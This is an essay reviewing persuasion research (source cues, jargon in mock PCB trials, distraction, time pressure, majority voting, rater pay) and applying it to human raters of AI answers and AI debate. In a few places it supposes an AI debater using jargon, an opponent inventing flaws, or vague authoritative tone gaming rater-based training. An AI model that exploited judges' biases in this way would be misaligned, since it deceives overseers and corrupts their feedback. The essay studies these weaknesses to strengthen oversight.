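Suppose the answer about the two medicines contains the sentence "serious interactions are uncommon in practice". This could mean that researchers looked for interactions and found few, or that nobody has looked. A rater who believes a hospital pharmacist wrote the answer expects it to be sound, so she assumes the first meaning and counts the sentence in the answer's favour. If she believed the answer came from an anonymous forum, she would be more likely to assume the second meaning and count the sentence against it. In both cases she has thought about the argument and feels that she is judging what it says.

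Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trusting reader takes an ambiguous claim favourably 70 percent of the time and a distrustful reader does so 30 percent of the time. If each favourable reading counts as +1 and each unfavourable one as −1, after three claims the trusting reader's total is +1.2 on average and the distrustful reader's is −1.2. After ten claims, the totals are +4 and −4, so careful reading has pushed the two further apart. If they average their impressions instead of adding them, the gap stays the same however much they read. They might take clear claims favourably 95 and 90 percent of the time, so there is little gap to begin with.

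It is often sensible to consider who wrote an unclear sentence when interpreting it, since pharmacists do usually check. But if the rater then treats her favourable interpretations as evidence separate from her trust in the pharmacist, she makes the mistake of counting the pharmacist's reputation twice. Chaiken and Maheswaran found two paths from source to verdict, which is consistent with double counting but does not prove it, because both paths could also influence a reader who counted the source only once.

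Careful people are better at telling good cues from bad ones. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe a 1998 experiment by Darke and colleagues in which students received no arguments, only a poll showing that 80 percent of students supported a comprehensive exam or that 80 percent opposed it. Students whom the exam could affect came up with thoughts that leaned towards the majority view, and these thoughts influenced their opinions. They gave more weight to a poll of 1,000 students than to a poll of ten, whereas students without a stake followed either one. Motivation made the first group better at judging the poll, but the poll still influenced their thinking about the exam.

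When arguments are clear, careful readers seem to assess them separately from the source. Reimer, Mata and Stoecklin (2004), in *The Use of Heuristics in Persuasion*, gave 97 psychology students in Basel an article that proposed fewer compulsory credits in biological psychology. Its supposed author was either a psychology student close to his master's degree or a younger chemistry student. On a scale from −4 to +4, readers rated the strong arguments at 1.8 and the weak ones at −2.5, and the author's description made no difference (F = 0.01). But the two descriptions did not differ much, and a more eminent author, such as a Nobel laureate, might have had more effect.

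Motivating raters more should therefore help most with errors they can recognise. If Answer B gives a maximum dose in one paragraph and exceeds it in the next, a motivated rater is more likely to catch it. If she reads in B that serious interactions are uncommon, she may think harder about the sentence and still lack the evidence to settle what it means. Another reader's opinion might not help much either, if both see the same confident presentation. She needs evidence from outside the text, such as an interaction database.

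Knowledge of the subject would probably keep judges from relying on the source in the case of the two medicines, since a pharmacologist could supply the missing facts. It is a less reliable remedy in politics, where people often have a side to defend. *Biased Systematic Processing* (2016) cites research in which politically sophisticated citizens also looked for evidence that confirmed their views and criticised arguments against them.

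The experiment also suggests how training on raters' verdicts could favour vagueness. Careful raters may reject a plainly false claim but accept a vague one made in an authoritative tone. This is an extrapolation, because Chaiken and Maheswaran varied the name of the source, not the tone of the text. If tone works the same way, it will be harder to control, because an organiser can hide a name from raters but cannot easily remove the tone from an answer.

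### When a clash makes people look harder

Indifferent readers sometimes examine arguments. In Maheswaran and Chaiken's 1991 work, they did so when other people's opinions, which served as the cue, clashed with the content. A second experiment, in which the researchers told everyone that the task was unimportant, gave the same result.

The 1994 experiment seems to contradict this, because people with an unimportant task followed the source even when *Consumer Reports* gave weak arguments, which should have been a clash. A likely explanation is that the two experiments involved different kinds of clash. In 1991, the content could be favourable when the majority's opinion was unfavourable, or the reverse, and a reader could notice this by skimming. In 1994, the description of the XT-100 was always favourable, and the only surprise was that a respected magazine supported its praise so poorly.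 A reader would notice that only if she was already weighing the arguments.

A rater in a hurry may therefore stop and reread when a reputable-looking answer recommends the opposite of what she expected. She is less likely to reread when it gives bad reasons for the recommendation she expected. An ambiguous answer should alert her even less, since it could have come from either a good source or a bad one.

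Surprise can also reduce scrutiny. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) contrast the 1991 finding with research in which people processed a message less carefully when its source took an unexpected position. For example, a drug company that warns against its own product may seem so honest that readers see no need to check the warning. The effect depends on whether the surprise makes the reader doubt the message or trust it more.

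### One process or two

Kruglanski and Thompson argue that cues and arguments persuade people in the same way. In their view, both are evidence from which a reader draws a conclusion using an if-then rule. In their example, Dr Smith, a noted environmental specialist, says that freon in household appliances destroys the ozone layer and that governments should ban it. A reader who believes that anything that thins the ozone layer should be illegal reasons from the ozone claim, while a reader who believes that experts' opinions are valid reasons from Dr Smith's expertise. Both combine a rule with a fact to reach a conclusion. How much motivation and attention this takes depends on how long and complicated the evidence is, whether it is a credential or an argument.

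Kruglanski and Thompson argued that cues seemed special because researchers had made them easy to process. They examined thirteen prominent experiments from the two dual-process traditions and judged the cue easier to take in than the arguments in all of them. In nine, the cue also came first. In the 1981 exam experiment, a short statement identified the source and eight developed arguments followed, so an indifferent student may have absorbed just the easy part. In two of the thirteen, however, including Chaiken's 1980 experiment with the likable administrator, the cue was about as long as the arguments.

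Kruglanski and Thompson report four experiments that varied difficulty. All used students at the University of Maryland and the familiar proposal for a comprehensive exam. In the first, 102 students read a one-page résumé of a Mr David Whittaker and then his letter supporting the exam, which made two strong arguments and four fairly weak ones. Both versions of the résumé began with the same degree in communications, but further down, one listed work on university curricula and the other listed work on physical education for young children. Students had to read the page properly to find out whether Whittaker was an expert on the subject. Only some of the students had a stake in the exam.

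In the second experiment, all 111 students had a stake, but half had to keep a nine-digit number in mind while they read. The third repeated this with 126 students and added a version with the résumé cut to two sentences. The fourth left out Whittaker and varied only the arguments. Its 174 students read two one-sentence arguments followed by six longer ones, and each set was either strong or weak, independently of the other.

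The table shows how much more the students agreed with the proposal, on a scale from −4 to +4, when the source was an expert or the arguments were strong. The differences come from the averages that Kruglanski and Thompson report.

| What varied | Students with a stake and full attention | Students without a stake, or distracted |
|---|---|---|
| One-page résumé, first experiment | 1.17 | −0.53 |
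| One-page résumé, second experiment | 1.45 | −0.74 |
| One-page résumé, third experiment | 1.86 | −1.08 |
| Two-sentence credentials, third experiment | 1.09 | 1.86 |
| One-sentence arguments, fourth experiment | 0.20 | 1.27 |
| Longer arguments, fourth experiment | 1.61 | 0.08 |

A long description of the source's credentials increased support for the proposal only among students with the motivation and attention to study it, which is the pattern usually seen with arguments. One-sentence arguments mattered mainly to students who had no stake in the proposal, as cues usually do. These results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the dual-process theories, in which more thinking always reduces the influence of source information and increases that of arguments.

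The evidence fits the single-process model imperfectly. The result for one-sentence arguments only just reached significance, with F = 3.99 against a cut-off of about 3.90. Those arguments also came first, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of brevity from that of order. In all three experiments, distracted or indifferent students given the long résumé agreed less with the expert than with the non-expert. Each of these gaps could be chance, but a rough pooling gives p of about .03. The model predicts that such readers will be unaffected by a credential they have not absorbed, so it does not explain why they would agree less with the expert.

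### What the dual-process side can reply

The article drew fifteen commentaries, including ones by Petty and Chaiken with their colleagues, and *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message* (1999) is the reply to them. Petty and Cacioppo's model already contained one defence of two routes, because it allows the same feature to be a cue for one person and an argument for another. A student who studies a whole page to establish whether Whittaker understands university curricula is elaborating, and the theory predicts that motivation will help her. Likewise, a one-sentence argument might work as a cue for an indifferent student.

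The defence is fair to what Petty and Cacioppo wrote. But Kruglanski and Thompson reply that, in practice, the experiments had always contrasted information about the source or setting with the content of the message. If researchers can reclassify cues and arguments after the fact, as they did with the endorsers' hair in the shampoo study, the two-route theory predicts the same results as a theory about difficulty. It then needs an independent way to tell which route a reader took.

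Another reply draws on the 1994 experiment. A source can bias careful reading when a letter mixes strong and weak arguments, as Whittaker's did, so the motivated students may have read his arguments more kindly when they knew he was an expert. Kruglanski and Thompson tested this by having students list their thoughts. After the long résumé, students' thoughts about the exam in general and the arguments they had come up with themselves together explained the source effect, while their thoughts about the letter's arguments did not. After the two-sentence credentials, thoughts about the letter's arguments did explain it, as Chaiken and Maheswaran had found. The data collected by critics of the two-route theories therefore also showed biased reading of mixed arguments. This bias cannot explain the fourth experiment, which had no source.

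The single-process model can accommodate this bias, but it holds that any early piece of evidence can bias how readers judge a later one. A compelling argument should therefore also improve the reader's opinion of its author. The Basel students' ratings fit this prediction, as strong arguments raised the author's perceived expertise by about 1.6 points, while the description of him raised it by 0.7.

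*On the Interplay between Heuristic and Systematic Processes in Persuasion* (Reimer, Mata and colleagues, 2005) reports another experiment, with 100 students, that suggests how readers use this impression. The standardised coefficient for the effect of argument quality on opinion fell from 0.54 to 0.38 once the analysis accounted for perceived expertise. Some students may have inferred from good arguments that the author was competent, and then trusted him. In follow-up studies, this indirect effect tended to be stronger among people who thought they knew little about the subject. The analysis can't rule out that students thought better of the author because they liked his proposal. But if the indirect effect is real, a rater who knows no pharmacology could read an answer closely, conclude from its technical reasoning that the writer is an expert, and accept a dosage she hasn't checked.

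### A long credential or a one-line argument

The two views agree about the usual case, a short credential followed by long arguments, and Kruglanski and Thompson say that the dual-process models work very well there. The views make different predictions when an organiser changes the format. Suppose a hurried rater receives a page of documentation about how a medical AI was trained and tested. A simple dual-process account treats the page as source information and predicts that it will influence her more than it would a careful rater. The single-process model predicts that it will influence her less, unless someone condenses it to a line. The page's length alone could still impress her, but length is itself a short, easy cue.

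Suppose the correct answer begins with a plain sentence saying that the official guideline forbids the combination. On the simple dual-process account, a hurried rater will give this argument less weight than a careful rater would. The single-process model predicts that it can persuade even a rater who won't read the rest. In a later presentation, Kruglanski (2020) adds that relevance matters as well as ease. When the more relevant information came first, it persuaded people with high and low motivation alike, but when it came later, it was more persuasive to people with high motivation.

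Putting the decisive reason first, in a single sentence, is therefore easy to try with raters who have little time, but it won't help them judge whether the reason is true. Kruglanski and Thompson cite a 1997 experiment by Howard in which "don't put all your eggs in one basket" persuaded uninvolved or distracted people more than "don't risk everything on a single venture", which means the same and is about as long. A false guideline in one familiar phrase might persuade raters just as well.

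## Mock jurors and complex testimony: what low ability does

Jurors in a civil trial may badly want to reach the right verdict but be unable to follow the science it depends on. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) staged such a trial on video for 54 mock jurors from the Princeton area of New Jersey. The jurors were members of the public with a median age of 48, and a third had served on a real jury.

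In the hour-long video, a man claimed that he had got cancer from exposure at work to polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of industrial chemicals. The company admitted the exposure, so the only question was whether it had caused his cancer. The only evidence came from two professors, one for each side. The company's expert always had impressive credentials and spoke in technical language, but the plaintiff's expert, a biochemist called Dr Fallon, varied. Some jurors learned that he had degrees from prestigious universities, had published 45 articles on cancer and edited a biology journal. Others learned that he had degrees from obscure institutions, taught at a large state university and had published far less.

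Dr Fallon then gave his evidence in either plain or technical language. In the plain version, he explained that a researcher had linked PCBs to liver disease, liver cancer and diseases of the immune system. In the technical version, he spoke of tumour induction and used medical terms for an enlarged liver and wasted lymphoid tissue. The two versions were almost equally long, and four graduate students in molecular biology judged that they conveyed the same information. However, in the passage that Cooper and colleagues print, the plain version includes humans among the species with liver disease, while the technical one mentions only animals. This difference does not affect a comparison between the two sets of credentials, because the jurors being compared heard the same words.

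### The verdicts, recalculated

Each juror gave a verdict without discussing the case, rated their confidence in it and estimated the probability that PCBs had caused the illness. Cooper and colleagues combined verdict and confidence into one scale, from −9 (certain that the plaintiff was wrong) to +9 (certain that he was right).

| | Technical, impressive credentials | Technical, moderate credentials | Plain, impressive credentials | Plain, moderate credentials |
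|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts for the plaintiff | 91% | 64% | 64% | 83% |
| Estimated probability that PCBs were the cause | 96% | 49% | 53% | 70% |
| Verdict and confidence combined | 6.45 | 1.28 | 1.86 | 4.17 |

Cooper and colleagues report p = .001 by Fisher's exact test for the first two verdict figures, 91 against 64 percent, but that cannot be right. The percentages and group sizes imply that 11 of 12 jurors found for the plaintiff in one group and 10 of 16 in the other. (The plain-language groups would then be 9 of 14 and 10 of 12, for a total of 40 plaintiff verdicts, as the article reports.) If credentials made no difference, at least 11 of the 21 plaintiff verdicts would fall in the group of 12 by chance about 9 percent of the time. The one-sided p is therefore .09, and the two-sided p is .18.

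The interaction between credentials and language also shrinks when recalculated. The article gives a chi-squared value of 6.91 for the verdicts, but the same counts yield about 4.4 (p = .035). This result is still approximate, because only one juror in the first group voted for the defence.

The finding rests on the continuous measures. With technical testimony, better credentials raised the estimated probability by 47 points and the combined score by about 5. The interactions gave F = 12.99 for probability and 4.77 for the combined score. The averages limit how wrong the F for probability can be, which matters because the error in the verdict statistics might lead a reader to distrust these figures too. Answers between 0 and 100 can vary only so much around a given average, and even with the greatest possible variation, the interaction for probability would have an F of about 6 (p of about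 .02).

The sample was still very small. Cooper and colleagues also assigned people to a version of the trial in 19 whole sessions of two to eight, but analysed the jurors as if each had been assigned individually. Fourteen of the jurors came from a retirement community, so one or two sessions of retirees could have skewed the results for a group of twelve.

### What the jurors did with the credentials

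Dual-process theories predict that when jurors' ability falls, cues affect their verdicts more and argument quality affects them less. The experiment tested only the first prediction. It varied a cue and the jurors' ability, and the cue had a larger effect when ability was lower. Cooper and colleagues conclude that jurors who heard plain testimony relied mainly on its content, but the experiment did not vary argument quality. No juror heard a weak case in plain language, so we can't tell whether these jurors would have noticed the weakness.

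The jurors rated Dr Fallon's technical arguments as stronger when he had impressive credentials, although the arguments were identical, so they did not simply ignore the arguments and defer to him. They may have heard the evidence more charitably, as Chaiken and Maheswaran's careful readers did with the mixed description of the answering machine, or reasoned that such an eminent scientist must have had good arguments. They gave their verdicts before these ratings, so some may only have been justifying a decision.

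On a ten-question true/false quiz, where guessing would score five, the jurors averaged 7.3, with no difference between the groups. Those who heard the technical version apparently remembered as much as the others, just as the indifferent students had in the 1981 exam experiment. A juror can remember that a study found lymphoid atrophy without being able to judge whether this makes cancer more likely. But the experiment provided no direct evidence that jargon reduced understanding. That evidence comes from a pilot test, in which people rated the technical testimony much harder to understand, at 9.3 out of 10 against 5.2 for the other version.

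### When an eminent expert speaks plainly

With plain testimony, the less eminent Dr Fallon did better on all three measures in the table. Both theories predict that plain language will shrink the advantage of good credentials, but neither predicts a reversal. None of the three differences was significant, so they may be due to chance. The reversal still accounts for about a quarter of the interaction for probability and about two fifths of the interaction for verdicts.

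When the eminent expert spoke plainly, jurors' estimates of the probability fell from 96 to 53 percent, a significant difference. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people expect a distinguished professor to be hard to follow and react badly when he isn't, but they call this speculation. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, discuss the related idea that audiences hold high-status experts to a higher standard and penalise them more for a poor explanation. That would account for the fall if jurors took simple language as a sign of a poor explanation.

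Another possibility is that the jargon was itself a cue but worked only in combination with strong credentials, because it made Dr Fallon sound like the authority his CV described. When his credentials were moderate, jargon didn't help him and may have hurt, since the estimate was 49 percent with technical language and 70 percent with plain language. If this pattern is real, an AI debater that adds jargon to its case would benefit mainly with judges who already think it an authority.

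### Later juries

Cooper and Neuhaus (2000), in *Hired Gun Effect*, ran three more experiments with mock jurors. Jurors neither liked nor believed experts who earned high fees and testified often, and in the third experiment this happened mostly when the testimony was complex. This supports the idea that jurors turn to the source when they can't follow the content, although Cooper led both projects and an independent replication would count for more. The cue is also more reasonable than it may look, because a large fee is evidence about a witness's motives, and jurors need that evidence more when they can't check his chemistry.

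The three studies by Gittings and colleagues were much larger, with 1,853 mock jurors in total, and their results were less favourable. The jurors read testimony about touch DNA, the genetic material people leave on things they handle. The expert had either a doctorate or a bachelor's degree, and in the first two studies was either the technician who had handled the evidence or a supervisor who had not. Neither the degree nor the role had a consistent effect on verdicts, but how satisfying jurors found the explanation consistently predicted them. Jurors who found it more satisfying rated the expert's expertise higher, and higher ratings went with verdicts that matched the testimony.

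These studies averaged about 600 participants each, so they would very likely have detected an effect of credentials as large as the one in the PCB trial. But they did not compare jargon with plain language, so they don't test whether credentials matter more when jurors can't follow the testimony. A degree is also a weaker signal of expertise than a distinguished career.

Satisfaction is the juror's own impression, so the result does not show that arguments mattered more than cues. A juror could be satisfied with an explanation that a specialist would reject, and one who had already decided to convict might well say that the explanation satisfied her. In the third study, Gittings and colleagues tried to change satisfaction by altering the expert's confidence, clarity and fluency. Confidence and fluency can persuade a juror who does not follow the reasoning, though clarity may help her follow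 it.

### Jurors who heard what was wrong with the evidence

None of these experiments had a correct verdict. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, adapted the PCB case so that it had one, at least by scientific standards. One expert presented a published, peer-reviewed rat study with a control group and realistic doses. The other presented an unpublished study with no control group and less realistic doses. The experts' credentials were similar, and the side with the better study varied from jury to jury. The jurors were 192 students in 32 juries of six.

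Every jury heard lawyers question both experts about their qualifications, fees and previous court appearances. Half also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weaker study. Verdicts were scored from 1 to 22, with 22 meaning complete confidence in the verdict that the better study supported. Before any discussion, jurors who heard about the flaws averaged 16.3 and the others averaged 15.3. Salerno and colleagues put the effect at 4.2 points (p = .002) in a model that also accounts for discussion and need for cognition, but these plain averages differ by only 1 point. Both groups leaned towards the right verdict from the start, perhaps because the testimony was at the reading level of a 13- or 14-year-old.

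The cross-examination made more difference after the jurors had talked. Those who had heard about the flaws then rated the expert with the better study 1.6 points above his opponent on a six-point credibility scale, compared with a gap of 0.4 in the other juries. Without the lawyer's help, jurors who did not much enjoy thinking seemed to become less accurate during discussion, although the decline was just short of significance (p = .058).

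So a judge who cannot find a flaw herself may be able to use one that someone else points out, which is the hope behind debate between AI systems. But the lawyer in this experiment pointed only to real flaws. An opponent who is free to invent flaws could mislead the same jurors, who would often be unable to tell them from real ones.

Cues were not always harmful in these discussions. Juries were more likely to reach the correct verdict when jurors on the scientifically correct side talked more about the experts' credentials and fees, rather than their research. Presumably these points were easier to explain to jurors who had not followed the science. The finding is a correlation across 32 juries, 13 of which reached the correct verdict.

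### Why distraction helps a weak case

Psychologists can also reduce ability without changing the message. In a 1976 experiment, Petty, Wells and Brock played students either a strong or a weak recorded argument for higher tuition fees. As they listened, the students had to note where Xs appeared on a screen. Some saw no Xs, and others saw 4, 12 or 20 a minute. As the Xs became more frequent, the strong argument persuaded students less and the weak argument persuaded them more.

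Distraction suppresses the thoughts a message would otherwise have provoked. Suppose an undistracted listener has eight thoughts about a strong message and eight about a weak one. Six of her thoughts about the strong message are favourable and two are not, a balance of +4. The weak message gets two favourable thoughts and six objections, a balance of −4. If distraction halves the number of thoughts of each kind, the balances become +2 and −2. The strong message is now less persuasive because she missed some of its merits, and the weak one is more persuasive because she raised fewer objections. This happens only if she can still hear the arguments, since a distraction that drowned them out would leave her with nothing to react to.

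The same arithmetic applies to a judge who compares a right answer with a wrong one. If the balances above are her thoughts about the two answers, the right one leads by 8 when she gives it her full attention and by 4 when she is distracted. If the wrong answer is better presented, and this is worth 5 points to her in either state, the right answer wins by 3 when she can concentrate and loses by 1 when she can't. The cue decides the verdict when she is distracted, even though its effect on her is no stronger than before.

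In the earlier formula, q has fallen and c has stayed the same. The 1976 experiment shows only the fall in q, since it varied the arguments but no cues. Cooper and colleagues' results suggest that c can also rise. So does Kruglanski and Thompson's third experiment, in which the two-sentence credentials had a larger effect on distracted students.

### Text that readers cannot follow

Technical words are hard to understand, but they can also sound impressive, and Cooper and colleagues could not separate the two effects. In *Comprehension's Role in Persuasion*, Ratneshwar and Chaiken (1991) changed how well people understood a description of a new product by varying how long they could look at it in the first study and how much background knowledge they had in the second. They credited the invention to either an expert or a novice. The inventor's expertise influenced only the people who understood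 little. The sound of jargon cannot explain this result, because the researchers did not vary the wording.

The second study also suggests a remedy, since an organiser can supply background knowledge. A page on how drugs interact might help the rater with the two medicines more than a warning to ignore the formatting, although none of these experiments tested that.

Obscurity does not always help a well-credentialed author. In a pilot study, Ratneshwar and Chaiken found that readers blamed the source for a text they could not understand and thought less of the message. In the PCB pilot, by contrast, jargon did not lower Dr Fallon's credibility. Listeners may be more willing to blame themselves when a professor discusses toxicology. They may also forgive difficult prose more readily than nonsense. Cooper and colleagues point out that a 1974 experiment by Eagly made a message "complex" by putting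 its sentences in random order.

### Deadlines

A shortage of time should have the same effect, but the evidence is more complicated. Cooper and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Mackie and Worth as showing that time pressure pushes people towards shortcuts, though its finding was narrower. Mackie and Worth put some students in a good mood and left others in a neutral one, then had them read strong or weak arguments against their own views, either for a limited time or for as long as they liked. Students in a neutral mood told the strong arguments from the weak ones even under the time limit. The cheerful students did so only when they could take their time, and then they read for longer than the others.

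A deadline therefore does not always remove the effect of argument strength. It did so here only for readers who were already at a disadvantage, and it is unclear whether they lacked ability or motivation. Mackie and Worth thought that a good mood takes up mental capacity. But *Mood and persuasion* (1990), which reports two experiments with 162 women students, offers evidence that motivation may be involved. Happy students were equally persuaded by strong and weak arguments unless the researchers told them to pay attention to the content. That instruction could not have increased their capacity, so they had probably been able to weigh the arguments all along.

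Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, studied time pressure directly in three experiments, with 200 high-school students and 144 trainee teachers in all. They looked at first impressions, ethnic stereotypes and numerical estimates, and expected people in a hurry to settle on the first plausible idea. Kruglanski (2004), in *The Psychology of Closed Mindedness*, describes the results of two of the experiments. In the first, people forming an impression of someone gave more weight to early information when they were short of time, and less when they expected to have to justify their judgement.

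The experiment on numbers asked people to estimate the chances of compound events. If seven things each have a 90 percent chance of happening, the chance that all seven will happen is only 48 percent, but people tend to start from 90 and adjust too little. Time pressure made this kind of error larger. The task had no speaker or message, so the effect of hurry is not specific to persuasion. Hurry may also affect the constant a in the formula, since a rater in a hurry could favour whichever of two answers she reads first, although forming a first impression of a person differs from choosing between texts.

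In Kruglanski's account, time pressure affects motivation as well as ability, because a deadline makes people want a definite answer, whatever it is. He says tiredness has the same effect. He describes an experiment in which psychology students played a personnel manager, some around the time of an ordinary class and others just after a final exam. The students who had sat the exam asked to see fewer pages about a job candidate before judging him.

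The two accounts of time pressure differ on whether a five-minute limit could affect a rater who needs only three. It should not if a deadline only takes away reading time, but it could if a deadline also makes her want to be finished. Kruglanski and Freund predicted that time pressure would make more difference to people who were worried about being wrong, presumably because people without that worry settle early anyway. On that view, a short limit does the most damage to the verdicts of conscientious raters.

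Hurried people may not realise that they have missed anything. According to Kruglanski, experiments found that people were more confident under time pressure or with background noise, probably because they had thought of fewer alternatives. A judge who lacks the time to weigh the arguments may therefore still feel sure enough of her verdict to reach her sufficiency threshold. An organiser who tries to improve a training set by discarding the verdicts that raters felt unsure about could end up keeping the hasty ones.

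## Several raters on one item: shared responsibility, pay and accountability

An organiser who doesn't trust a single hasty verdict can collect several on the same item. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) describes this as common practice. The simplest way to combine the verdicts is to take the one with the most votes. Extra votes help most when raters make different mistakes. Dual-process theories give reason to expect less benefit, because a rater who knows that others are judging the same item may think less about it, and raters who think less are more likely to rely on the same cue.

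### Thinking less in a group

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* lists personal responsibility among the sources of motivation. Petty, Harkins and Williams (1980), in *The Effects of Group Diffusion of Cognitive Effort on Attitudes*, tested this by telling some students that they alone would evaluate a message and others that they shared the job with a group. The students rated a message with either strong or weak arguments and listed their thoughts. Those who shared the job had fewer favourable thoughts about strong arguments and fewer unfavourable thoughts about weak ones. They also rated the strong message lower, and the weak message higher, than the sole evaluators. Distraction had produced the same pattern in the 1976 experiment with the Xs, but here nothing prevented the students from thinking.

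*Cognitive effort in additive task groups* (1985) reports a similar result for judgments that combine several attributes. In the second of its two small experiments (41 people), participants who judged alone used more of the available information than those who shared responsibility. A linear model also predicted the sole judges' verdicts better, which suggests that they applied their standards more consistently.

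Inconsistency does limited harm in a vote because random lapses tend to cancel out. Reliance on a shared cue does more harm. The two studies support a fall in q, the weight on arguments in the earlier formula, but neither varied a cue, so they provide no evidence about c, the weight on cues.

A fall in q alone can be enough, though. Suppose the right answer is one unit better in arguments and one unit worse in polish. A rater working alone with q = 1.2 and c = 0.6 picks it 65 percent of the time. If sharing the job lowers q to 0.4 and leaves c unchanged, the same rater picks it 45 percent of the time. The majority of a large panel of such raters would almost always be wrong about this pair, so the panel would do worse than the one careful rater.

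These experiments did not involve AI outputs, and professional raters may react differently. The effect also depends on what raters believe, so an organiser may be able to reduce it by not telling them how many others will see the same pair.

### Three raters and one cue

The next example also uses invented numbers. In 80 percent of pairs, the better-presented answer is right, and each rater chooses correctly 80 percent of the time. In the other 20 percent, it is wrong, and each rater chooses correctly only 30 percent of the time. Apart from the influence of presentation, the raters make their mistakes independently.

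| | One rater is right | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs where polish favours the right answer | 80% | 90% |
| Pairs where polish favours the wrong answer | 30% | 22% |
| All pairs | 70% | 76% |
| All pairs, if mistakes were fully independent | 70% | 78% |

If three raters each judge 70% of pairs correctly and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is correct with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. Voting therefore removes 8.4 percentage points of error. It removes only 6 points when the raters share a cue such as polish, if each is right 80% of the time on the 80% of pairs where polish is not misleading and 30% of the time on the rest. The vote is then correct with probability 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.216 = 0.760. On the pairs where polish is misleading, voting lowers accuracy from 30% to 21.6%.

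The difference looks small with only three raters. With thousands, a panel of independent raters would be right almost every time, while a panel whose raters shared the cue would never exceed 80 percent. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases where common circumstances push every member's chance of being right below 50 percent. A weaker cue would not set such a limit. If polish only reduced each rater's accuracy to 55 percent on the misleading pairs, a large enough panel would still almost always get them right.

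*Odds Law* also gives a formula for the number of independent voters a panel is equivalent to, n/(1 + (n − 1)γ), where n is the panel's size and γ is the correlation between voters. In the example γ is about 0.19, so three raters are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and no panel is equivalent to more than about five. The formula describes how tightly the share of votes clusters, not how often the majority is right. Five independent raters would be right 84 percent of the time, and no number of raters with the shared cue could match that. Panels of AI judges have the same problem, and *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares AI agents with correlated errors to an echo chamber.

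Agreement is also a less reliable sign of quality than it seems. In the example, about 15 percent of unanimous verdicts are wrong, whereas 7 percent would be if mistakes were independent. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels, therefore treats agreement among judges as evidence that either the label is correct or the judges share a bias, such as a preference for longer responses. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) warns that agreement between human annotators can overstate quality when they have all seen the same machine suggestion.

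Some raters confer before reaching a verdict. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes annotators who labelled blurry video of shoppers and often turned their monitors to ask a neighbour whether someone was picking up an apple or putting it back. Asking probably improved many labels, but it also meant that two matching labels could reflect only one person's opinion.

If working alone raised a rater's accuracy from 70 to 76 percent, she would match the panel of three at a third of the cost. Giving some raters' votes more weight helps only if those raters are better at resisting the cue. Researchers have also tried this weighting with human judges of AI debates.

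### What different kinds of pay reward

Organisers can also try to make each rater work harder, which in Chaiken's model means raising the rater's sufficiency threshold. The studies of pay below did not measure this threshold, so its role in their results is a prediction from the model.

A flat fee per item should lower the threshold, because every extra minute on an item reduces the rater's hourly pay. At 40 cents an item, she earns $12 an hour if she spends two minutes on each and $4 an hour if she spends six. The pressure to hurry is greatest on the hardest pairs. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) points out that the usual fixed price treats all items as if they took the same effort.

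Hourly pay removes the penalty for slow work but gives a rater no reason to want more confidence. Her confidence threshold then depends on her own standards and on supervision. An hourly rate can also work much like a flat fee. Crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) received $12 an hour based on an estimate of how long the task would take, with the payment raised if the estimate proved too short. If everyone gets the same sum, someone who reads more slowly than expected still earns less per hour. Time targets can also penalize slow work. *Making Data Work Count* describes handling times that were measured in the first hour of work on a new dataset and did not reflect the fatigue of doing the same task all day, possibly for several weeks.

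A bonus for accuracy should raise the threshold if the rater thinks she can win it and more reading would help. Beck and colleagues tested such a bonus with 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States, who checked ten greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them and planted the errors. Everyone earned £1.95. Half could also win £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate 10 percent, but the offer did not improve accuracy.

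The incentive was weak. A worker with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence from it, about 4 percent of the basic fee, and workers who doubted they could reach the top tenth had even less reason to try harder. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already doing their best on a task too difficult for some of them. Workers caught 82 percent of the mistyped numbers, but only 31 percent of the errors they could find only by understanding the reporting rules.

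Time was also a poor guide to quality. Workers spent an average of 55 seconds on both the figures they judged correctly and those they got wrong, and total time had almost no correlation with accuracy (r below 0.04). However, slower workers did better in a regression that also accounted for workers' characteristics. If a bonus lengthened reading times, an organiser would still have to check whether the verdicts had improved.

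Earlier research on pay is mixed. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ho and others in which performance pay appeared to increase engagement, and studies from 2011 and 2013 in which it had no effect. Higher fixed pay has not consistently improved labels either. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying people in studies of human-AI decisions, warns that large bonuses may not produce better work. Paying for accuracy could plausibly help when raters are not putting in enough effort, but the evidence does not show that it reliably improves their judgments.

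The workers who checked emissions figures did respond to extra work. Half of them had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures and so missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68 percent against 66). In the formula, the extra work changed a, the general lean towards one verdict. An organiser who wants written reasons should therefore ask for the same amount of writing whichever answer the rater prefers.

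### Accurate according to whom?

To pay a bonus for accuracy, the organiser must be able to score verdicts, which is difficult without knowing the right answers. One method is to hide check questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model a worker who earns a bonus for passing such a check. The worker saves effort by aiming just above the pass mark, so in Chaiken's terms the bonus raises the worker's threshold only as far as the pass mark requires.

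They also ran an experiment with 90 annotators who compared AI responses. Some check questions looked like ordinary pairs, and others contained an instruction, such as to select the first option. Annotators who got every check question right did better on the remaining pairs than those who made a mistake, and the gap was larger for the check questions that looked like ordinary pairs. The experiment compared two ways of finding careful annotators, but did not test whether a bonus made anyone more careful.

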